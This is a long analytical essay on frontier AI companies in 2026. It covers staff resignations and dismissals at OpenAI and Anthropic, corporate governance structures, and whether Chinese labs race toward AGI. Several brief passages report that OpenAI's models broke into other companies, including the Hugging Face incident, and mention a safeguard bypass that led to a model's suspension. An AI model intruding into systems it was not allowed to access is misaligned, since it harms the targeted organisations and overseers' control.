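Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, had already left in February, with a resignation letter that Business Today (2026) describes as cryptic and philosophical. Coxon, who had signed the petition, was blunter. After three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he wrote in early September that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first"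 because they trusted nobody else to be as careful.

His testimony is better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe than of any safety compromises there. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected competitive pressure to make it do so. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. In the race model, fear of either rival raises enmity.

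Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to "call for different conditions", but Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon did not say what people should do about the danger. That probably limited what he could achieve, because he gave managers no specific demand to meet. His post still drew more than 150 million views within days. Two team leaders at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of it while still working there.

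There is no public evidence that Anthropic delayed anything because of him. According to Huamani (2026), the company had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Altman and Amodei also offered that month to open their companies to outside evaluators, but the hacking incidents and the coming share sales gave them other reasons to do so.

### The revolt over Brockman's donations

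OpenAI's staff made a more specific demand of Greg Brockman, the company's president. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Some researchers criticized the group openly. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to trace the dispute from June 1, when a senior executive showed staff a draft post about the company's politics.

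OpenAI workers were also giving their own money to the side that Anthropic favoured, Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

This is the best example of employees changing an executive's mind, because he cancelled a particular payment after they opposed it. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions mainly to how quickly its technology was advancing. The public was also turning against AI before the midterm elections, so executives might have changed course anyway.

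Cancelling a donation costs a company much less than postponing a launch. Regulation could slow OpenAI down later, but it would slow competitors too, so employees can support it without expecting their own shares to lose the most value. Demanding that OpenAI delay its next model even if competitors didn't delay theirs would be a much harder test of employees' power.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson came closer to making that demand. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, and in an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3 he wrote that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wanted frontier companies to work as rigorously as nuclear plants. Robinson argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then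 improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Robinson's criticism is stronger evidence of racing than Coxon's, because he had seen a dozen launches from the inside and blamed their pace. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that the company had also delayed a model's release over safety concerns. Robinson would presumably have wanted a delay, but OpenAI had strong reasons for one whether or not he resigned, because its models had broken into other companies.

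Robinson also said that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. When most of a workforce is that new, hiring can change its culture quickly.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, two days before Robinson's essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

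OpenAI said that the three employees it dismissed had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work depends on. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information policies, but did not disclose the details. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them over safety concerns or speaking out.

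The three gave their own account on October 8 in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It answers several specific accusations:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation as it went along.
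- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. After opening a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

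All three also denied leaking a story about Astra's design to *The Information*, and said it had damaged their own work.

The two sides don't seem to dispute that Korbak talked to METR or that Wang opened the email, but they disagree about whether the rules allowed these actions. If the rules were changing from week to week, a message could look like ordinary cooperation to its sender and a violation to a manager. Outsiders would need to see the policies and the messages to judge, and OpenAI has published neither.

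But the effect on other staff depends less on OpenAI's motive than on what they think the motive was. Suppose an employee has $5 million in unvested shares and thinks that speaking frankly to an outside evaluator raises the chance of dismissal by 2 percentage points. The conversation then has an expected cost of $100,000. The employee can see this risk without believing that OpenAI is punishing critics, as long as they believe that nobody knows what is allowed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

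OpenAI's argument also has some merit. If executives can't trust safety staff with secrets, they may show test results to fewer people, which would also make dangers harder to notice. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to enforce confidentiality, but doing so through vague rules and unexplained dismissals has significant drawbacks. To test whether the dismissals made staff less open, one could compare how many concerns staff raised before and after October, and check whether METR kept its access.

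### Should cautious people stay or leave?

On the day of the letter, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that for years he told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would fix them, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. An employee who says her presence makes a company safer may be reasoning the same way, especially if she is also waiting for her shares to vest.

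An employee who leaves warns the public, and can also slow the company directly if they are hard to replace and do not join a rival. Losing someone who trains models takes away some of a company's ability to move fast, while losing someone who reviews launches may only remove a source of objections. By this reasoning, Coxon's departure was more likely to slow Anthropic than Robinson's was to slow OpenAI.

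When cautious employees leave, a company may instead move faster, because the remaining staff are less likely to object. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the members who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, and that the organisation then loses their complaints. Some who leave also start competitors, as Anthropic's founders did, which may intensify the race.

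Worried employees do not necessarily slow a company down. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If worry alone made people leave, senior staff should be the least concerned. The people who stay may be those who have found a reason to, such as the belief that their company must win. In that case, keeping them would do little to slow the company down.

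Another reason to doubt that departures change a company much, according to Brookings, is that the replacements often have similar ideas. In the earlier example, the replacements' views determined whether the company ended up with 21 worried employees or 29.

The petition could help to settle the question because it lists 867 people by name. In a year or two, researchers could check whether the signatories had left more often than colleagues with similar jobs, and whether their replacements would sign something similar. To learn whether staying matters, they would also need internal records of how often a safety objection changed a launch. The most useful cases would be cautious reviewers who left for an unrelated reason, such as a family move. If the next few launches got less testing than similar launches elsewhere in the company, the reviewer had probably been slowing launches down. If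 they got as much testing, that would favour Bengio's advice.

### Staff councils

Employees might have more influence if they had options besides staying silent or resigning. Brookings proposes that they elect a board representative or form a version of other countries' works councils, through which staff formally advise executives. Staff could then press together for particular safety procedures, without one person taking all the risk.

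A council might not want to slow the company down. Only about 4% of employees at the three companies in the table had signed the petition by the first evening, and a council elected by all employees would also represent salespeople and employee shareholders who want the next launch. Brookings argues that sharing power with staff can make a company more competitive, which may reassure executives but doesn't much help anyone who wants the company to slow down.

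A works council's exact powers would therefore matter more than its existence. German works councils have a say over working hours, and their members have strong protection against dismissal, but they can't veto a product. At an AI company, even limits on overtime could leave a team some slack when a test fails, and a protected member could pass a warning to the board without risking the fate of Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A council of safety staff with the right to see test results and have its objections recorded would be better placed to slow a hasty launch, though executives could still overrule it.

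## Do ownership and legal form restrain a company?

Staff can advise against a launch, but a company's directors have the legal power to stop one. Whether they use it may depend on who can remove them and whose interests the law requires them to serve.

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors and can sue them. The directors appoint a chief executive, who makes most decisions about products. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest, so a board can choose caution. But shareholders who dislike the result can elect different directors. Several frontier companies have changed this arrangement to protect a mission or to keep their founders in charge.

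### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI began as a non-profit, which has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and usually only the directors or the state attorney general can enforce those duties in court. When OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, it created for-profit subsidiaries under the non-profit board and sold stakes in them. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, OpenAI advised investors to treat their money as something like a donation and capped their profits at up to 100 times their investment.

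The cap would have kept some of the wealth from AGI out of investors' hands, but it gave them little reason to accept delays. Someone who invested $10 million under a cap of 100 times the investment could still make $1 billion. Until their returns approached that limit, an extra dollar of profit was worth as much to them as it would have been without one.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not specify how much weight each deserves, and people outside the company cannot sue if directors neglect these interests. McDonnell and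 Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, argue that such a company can use the public interest as a pretext while pursuing profit. They think who chooses the board matters more than the company's legal form.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls the trust the company's main innovation. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. A trustee should therefore lose no money by electing a director who favours delay.

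Google DeepMind has no such body above it. It is a division of Alphabet, a listed company whose executives can overrule Hassabis. DeepMind negotiated for years for more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Meta is also listed, but Zuckerberg controls most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. Liang founded both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for it.

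| Company | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule or replace them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, or someone he designates | The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company |
| Anthropic | Its prospectus does not make this clear | A board whose majority the trust elects, though one seat needs the consent of a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | Google's executives | Alphabet's board, whose founders hold about half the votes |
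| Meta | Zuckerberg | A board that he can replace |
| DeepSeek | Liang | No outside owner with a known power to do so |

Founder control frees a company from investors but doesn't make it careful. DeepSeek could ignore outside investors because High-Flyer funded it, yet it ranked near the bottom of the AI Safety Index, though its low score was partly due to secrecy. A founder who cannot be outvoted is free to be cautious or reckless, so the founder's own beliefs matter more.

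### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

A board also can't stop a launch it doesn't know about. OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal control when the company rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, one of its directors at the time, later said that the board learned of the launch from Twitter.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

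More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, had offered jobs to all of them. The letter accused the directors of telling executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed.

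Many of the employees had money at stake. An investment firm was about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier that year. With Altman gone, outside investors began to pull out of such deals and considered valuing the shares at zero. Employees may also have signed because they admired Altman or resented a board that explained so little, and it is unclear which motive was strongest.

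The board kept its legal powers throughout, and no court or shareholder vote overruled it. But even directors who cared only about safety had a reason to give in. If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have built the same models there without a non-profit overseeing them. The directors would have lost their influence over the technology without slowing it much.

The crisis is a poor test of whether the board could have stopped a dangerous model, because the board's decision was to dismiss a chief executive. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Employees who would quit over the loss of a popular chief executive might accept a month's delay to a model, particularly if the board showed them that it had failed a test. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see both promise and limits in the episode, since the board acted against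 the company's commercial interests, but only for a few days.

### What OpenAI's foundation can do now

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation and give the non-profit a large stake. That October, when the plan was only a rumour, McDonnell and Rozenshtein had written that benefit status would be a "fig leaf". Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law cited by Stokel-Walker, says earlier proposals would have left the non-profit mainly giving out charitable grants, with little real control over the business.

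In May 2025, after outside objections and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI changed course and said that the non-profit would stay in control. The restructuring, completed that October, removed the profit caps and gave investors ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Altman or his designated substitute normally decides whether a model is safe enough, but the committee can overrule them. OpenAI agreed to these terms in a memorandum with California's attorney general, who can object if the company ignores them.

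On paper, this committee is better suited to stopping a launch than the board was in 2023, when its strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive. The committee can hold back one model without dismissing anyone, which gives staff much less reason to revolt. It would still need accurate information from the people whose launch it might delay.

The people who run the foundation could also be reluctant to use this power. Many of them also sit on the company's board, and Aprill thinks it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

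The OpenAI Foundation's wealth gives even unselfish directors a reason to hurry. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the foundation's 26% stake would be worth $260 billion. If delaying a launch then reduced the company's value by 5%, the foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on medical research or AI safety. A director could therefore sincerely consider launching sooner the charitable choice. Anthropic's trustees should not face this conflict, since their trust has no share in the profits.

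### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and listed on November 19. Its confidential filing in June had come days after a funding round that, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports, valued it above OpenAI for the first time. The prospectus describes five classes of stock, which separate votes from money:

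| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

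Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* how the founders' single Class F share works. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days. Until then, according to the prospectus, ordinary shareholders will generally not affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

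The trust is harder to assess. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust chooses four of the seven directors and can block important decisions. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) gives a more exact account based on the filing. The trust alone elects three directors, and other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

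That detail could decide a close vote. Suppose Amodei wants to launch a model, the three directors elected by the trust alone object, and the three elected by the founders agree with him. The seventh director then decides. If that director sides with Amodei, the trust cannot put in a replacement unless the committee agrees. The trust therefore securely controls only three of the four votes it needs to stop the launch.

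The trust has not always filled the seats it controls, either. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written shortly before the share sale, notes that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. The trust was set up to hold a majority on the board, but the vacancy left it with three of the six directors, and Amodei, the chief executive, could normally break a tie.

According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain risky actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But Stavros Gadinis, a law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, points out that the trust cannot manage the company or make directors' everyday decisions for them. If it disagrees with their decisions, it has to replace them, which could take too long to stop a launch planned for the following week. It also may not be able to replace a majority.

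The trustees' backgrounds may matter as much as their powers. The four trustees serving in October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and says the founders and employees together can overrule it. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. When the Harvard Law Review chapter came out, two of the original five had left without being replaced.

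It is also unclear who would make the trustees do their job. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. The Law Review chapter notes that shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but probably not trustees who let it do something profitable and unsafe.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

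Anthropic's prospectus says that directors must balance the mission, profit and the interests of people the company affects. It does not promise that the mission will always come before profit. Directors could cite this duty to justify delaying a launch for safety, or to justify going ahead because they believed the company needed the revenue to influence how others build AI.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic gave investors an unusual warning that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic keeps to Amodei's position that it will not slow down alone, and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to automate AI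 development. Someone who bought shares after reading this would expect the company to keep up with its rivals.

Google's 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which had no legal force. Anthropic's purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, and its directors have a legal duty to consider that purpose, but the duty is so loose that it would be hard to prove they had broken it.

### The amoral drift argument

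The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments over time, even if most shareholders would like to keep them. Suppose a careful company's shares are worth $100, and a bidder who plans to drop its precautions offers $120. A shareholder would give up $50 a share to prevent the resulting harm if the decision were hers alone. But she thinks her choice has only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so that chance of preventing the harm is worth half a cent a share to her. She sells for the $20 gain, and other shareholders reason the same way. Directors who foresee such a bid may drop the precautions first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

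Hart and Zingales suggest several defences against hostile takeovers, including special shares for founders and boards like those of charitable foundations. Anthropic has versions of both. A hostile bidder could buy all its Class A shares and still have only 49.9% of the general votes.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that even if these defences free an AI company's board from its shareholders, the board may still be unable to resist pressure for profit from employees and suppliers. Start-ups can rarely pay enough cash for scarce researchers and computing power, so they pay partly in shares. The chapter calls the employees and suppliers who receive them "superstakeholders", because they want high profits as much as any investor does and can also cripple the company by leaving. It concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably both drift towards maximizing profit.

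The 2023 crisis fits this argument well because OpenAI's leaders gave way to people they depended on, although the chapter describes its account of people's motives as speculative. OpenAI's later decision to remove the profit caps fits for the same reason, since the company said that donations and capped returns could not cover the cost of building AGI.

Other events fit less well. OpenAI did not abandon non-profit control altogether in its 2025 restructuring, though McDonnell and Rozenshtein had feared it would. The non-profit came out with an explicit power to halt releases, partly because two state governments had bargained for it. Employees do not always want more profit either. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff turned against Brockman's political donations.

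Suppliers can also push towards caution. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the government suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 after Amazon warned of a way to get around the model's safeguards. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and the related Mythos model, then imposed export controls that led the company to take them offline. This is the clearest case of someone stopping a frontier model against the company's wishes, and it involved neither a board nor a trust. Amazon's motives are unclear, however, since it also competes in AI.

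The chapter suggests paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust could judge the results. This might work for harms that appear quickly, like leaks of private data. But such awards typically pay out after three years, and a danger that a researcher contributed to may appear much later. Competitors could also attract staff by offering shares without conditions.

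### Permission to be careful

McDonnell and Rozenshtein are right that public benefit status cannot force a company to be careful, but it can protect directors who want the company to be careful. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk unfit to run it, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public.

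This protection matters less in a routine launch decision. According to the Law Review chapter, the business judgment rule already shields directors of ordinary companies who take the public into account. An ordinary board could postpone a model for a month and tell shareholders that an accident would cost more than the delay. Benefit status probably matters most in rare, expensive decisions, such as whether to sell the company or give up a profitable product for good.

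Companies owned by charitable foundations, which are common in Denmark, provide some evidence from outside AI. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that studies generally find them about as profitable as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. Evidence on their social conduct is scarcer but mildly favourable. So a company can be cautious and still profitable, at least in industries without a race to AGI. But a founder who leaves a business to a foundation may have been cautious to begin with, so foundation ownership might not be what makes these companies cautious.

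Research on these companies also suggests that they do better when foundation directors keep some distance from the managers and think of themselves as owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards reduce that distance. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but their one-year terms may be too short for them to feel like owners.

Some of the best-known examples of caution did not depend on an unusual structure. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, before its Long-Term Benefit Trust existed. The company was already a public benefit corporation, but its founders also controlled it and chose to wait. The trust may matter more later, when people with other priorities run the company.

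### Does going public make a company race harder?

A listed company has to publish its results every quarter, and investors can react harshly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz considered this poor growth by the company's standards. He notes that its estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. A fall of that size would lose an employee with $5 million in shares $200,000, and once the shares traded daily, the employee would see the loss immediately. Managers worried about losing such employees might be less willing to postpone a model near the end of a quarter.

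The founders' votes protect them from some of this pressure, because shareholders cannot replace them over a bad quarter. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this protection was the purpose of the special stock. But the votes do not protect the founders' wealth or the company's ability to hire with shares. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares and would keep about 48 million after giving away the 80% they have promised.

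Spending commitments may put more pressure on Anthropic than shareholders do. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Before the share sale, it had $131 billion in cash, about a sixth of that total. The bills will come due over several years, but a long pause would cut revenue much more than it would cut the bills. Anthropic made these commitments while it was still private, so a company can tie itself to rapid growth without having public shareholders.

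Selling shares raises money that could ease this burden. The company could also spend some of it on more testing, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, or it could spend all of it on chips.

The best argument that listing might slow a company down is that it requires disclosure. Gadinis expects investors to ask many questions and thinks the incentive to answer them could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's structure. Some of this disclosure has already happened. In early October, loops complained that Anthropic had published little about who controls it, and three weeks later Anthropic set out the voting rights in detail in its prospectus. Investors can also sue a listed company that misleads them, so its executives have a reason to avoid false claims about safety testing.

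But securities law protects investors, and a dangerous model could hurt other people too. A company that has warned its shareholders of a possible catastrophe can argue that they knew the risk, but the warning does not make the model safer. Lawyers may also advise executives to say less about problems that are still under investigation.

Nobody can measure the effect of Anthropic's listing on its caution yet, because the company has been public for only a few weeks. Its new disclosures are documented, but the claims that listing will shorten its testing or make it more careful are still predictions. Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller and offer little guidance. Google, which has a longer record, was listed and controlled by the same founders both when it held back LaMDA and when it rushed out Bard, so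 its ownership alone cannot explain the change.

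## Do companies race differently in China, the United States and Europe?

A company's country might affect how it races, because most of its staff, investors and regulators come from there and being based there can limit its access to chips. Most of the debate is about China. According to many Western accounts, Chinese companies care less about AGI than about cheap, useful products.

Even if that is true, they could still be racing, because a company can skip safety tests to win customers for a shopping assistant as easily as to reach AGI first. But what a company hopes to win affects how much caution it will give up, so the dispute over China's aims is a reasonable place to start.

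### Is the Chinese government pursuing AGI?

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that the United States is obsessed with AGI while Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and use in physical products. They store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, give models away so that developers will build on them, and put AI into cars, phones and robots. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, argues that Beijing favours cheap, exportable models because it does not assume that the country with the most powerful model will dominate. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes Chinese officials as intent on widespread use of AI that the state can monitor and steer.

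*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a 2025 Jamestown Foundation analysis, rejects this contrast. It traces official interest in AGI from a 2017 national plan, through a state-backed AGI institute that opened in Beijing in 2020, to local programmes in Anhui and Shanghai. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That August, the government's "AI+" plan set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown argues that everyday uses bring in money and political support, while research on general models frees China from foreign technology, so Beijing doesn't need to choose between them.

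Much of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which could describe an ordinary chatbot. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate about China's race to AGI between a believer and a sceptic. The believer noted that the Politburo had used the term in spring 2023. The sceptic replied that the party's newspaper had then explained it as AI that can do several kinds of task, and that the industry ministry's "AGI" funding was for data centres with just 1,024 chips. The ministry had also listed AGI alongside the metaverse. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially about the government, but warned that this could change.

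Jamestown's evidence is more recent but has the same weakness. The analysis says the AI+ plan contains "AGI-linked" targets and "AGI-adjacent" capabilities, so the link to AGI is partly Jamestown's own inference. A plan to put AI agents into factories, hospitals and public offices would look much the same whether or not the planners expected AGI.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two state-backed institutes in Wuhan that see adoption as the route to AGI, because they want AI to learn from a real environment as well as from stored text. One is building a "social simulator", which models a virtual society of millions of people and is meant to help officials manage the real one. Its executive director and chief scientist both used to be professors in the United States. The paper calls AGI a national goal, and the Wuhan work is good evidence that the state funds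 research towards it. But that work is a long research programme with social control among its aims, and there is no sign in it that anyone is cutting safety work to finish before the Americans.

Beijing has also been willing to slow companies down. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not engage in "unrestrained international competition". The believer in ChinaTalk's debate dismissed his statement as diplomacy, but regulators did delay Baidu, the search company. It demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for them to finish their rules and license it for general use.

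Signals from China in 2026 are mixed. Xi spoke about openness and AI safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. One analyst in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, interprets the emphasis on openness as an implicit rejection of an arms race in which a few months' lead is decisive. The same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. The authorities would have less reason to impose such limits if they expected little benefit from a lead.

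### What company leaders want

Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to its picture of Chinese companies, and they are large exceptions. Liang has said, "Our destination is AGI", and Wu has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Beijing start-up Moonshot and whom Brookings does not name as an exception, also called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, by contrast, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to reach it.

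Leaders may also adjust their message to their audience. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports on a panel that included Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, and a senior Tencent executive. The panellists broadly agreed that China treats AI as a way to raise productivity across the economy, not as a race centred on AGI. Moonshot's founder, however, considers little besides AGI worth doing. Both views could be sincere, since the panel was discussing national policy, but the panellists also had good reason to sound modest in front of a foreign audience worried about an arms race.

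Some of the apparent contradiction disappears once AGI is defined. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese laboratories generally mean AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and see it as one long-term goal among several. Wu has explained Alibaba's interest in similar terms, arguing that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry in the world. Someone who wants AGI for this reason is pursuing AGI and industrial use at once. The prize is then a share of a huge market, which several companies can divide, rather than a single victory that decides the future. In the race model, enmity is lower when losers can share the prize, because a rival's win hurts them less.

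DeepSeek changed the most in 2026. Until then, Liang had funded it with his own wealth. The Information reported in June that Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed the company into raising outside money for the first time. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) puts the round at $7 billion and lists a national AI investment fund among the backers. DeepSeek told investors that it would put research before short-term revenue and keep releasing open models as it works toward AGI. It has also begun preparing to go public.

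This looks like the reaction of a company in a race, and American products have influenced DeepSeek's plans before. According to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, Liang has said he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular. But a company can raise money without becoming less cautious.

If genuine, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* shows Liang telling investors that DeepSeek builds each model first of all to be useful to DeepSeek, because a model that speeds up the company's research is the fastest route to AGI. American frontier companies say much the same about automating research. Liang has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg could not verify it. But Fan and Li report that he suspended a second round of fundraising partly out of frustration at online reports of his remarks,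 which suggests that at least some of those reports were accurate.

### Do returning scientists bring Silicon Valley with them?

Chinese companies have also hired people who learned to build AI in America. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Yang did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google and Meta before returning to China in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). If people bring their attitudes to racing with them, such moves could make Chinese and American companies more alike.

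The number of researchers who return to China from abroad is easy to exaggerate. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* cites figures from the research institute Carnegie China showing that the share of top AI researchers who work in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The report attributes the rise to Chinese researchers increasingly staying at home, and those who never left don't bring back foreign habits. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, describes a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford which found that China was both regaining researchers who had spent years in America and producing builders of frontier models who had never trained, worked or published abroad.

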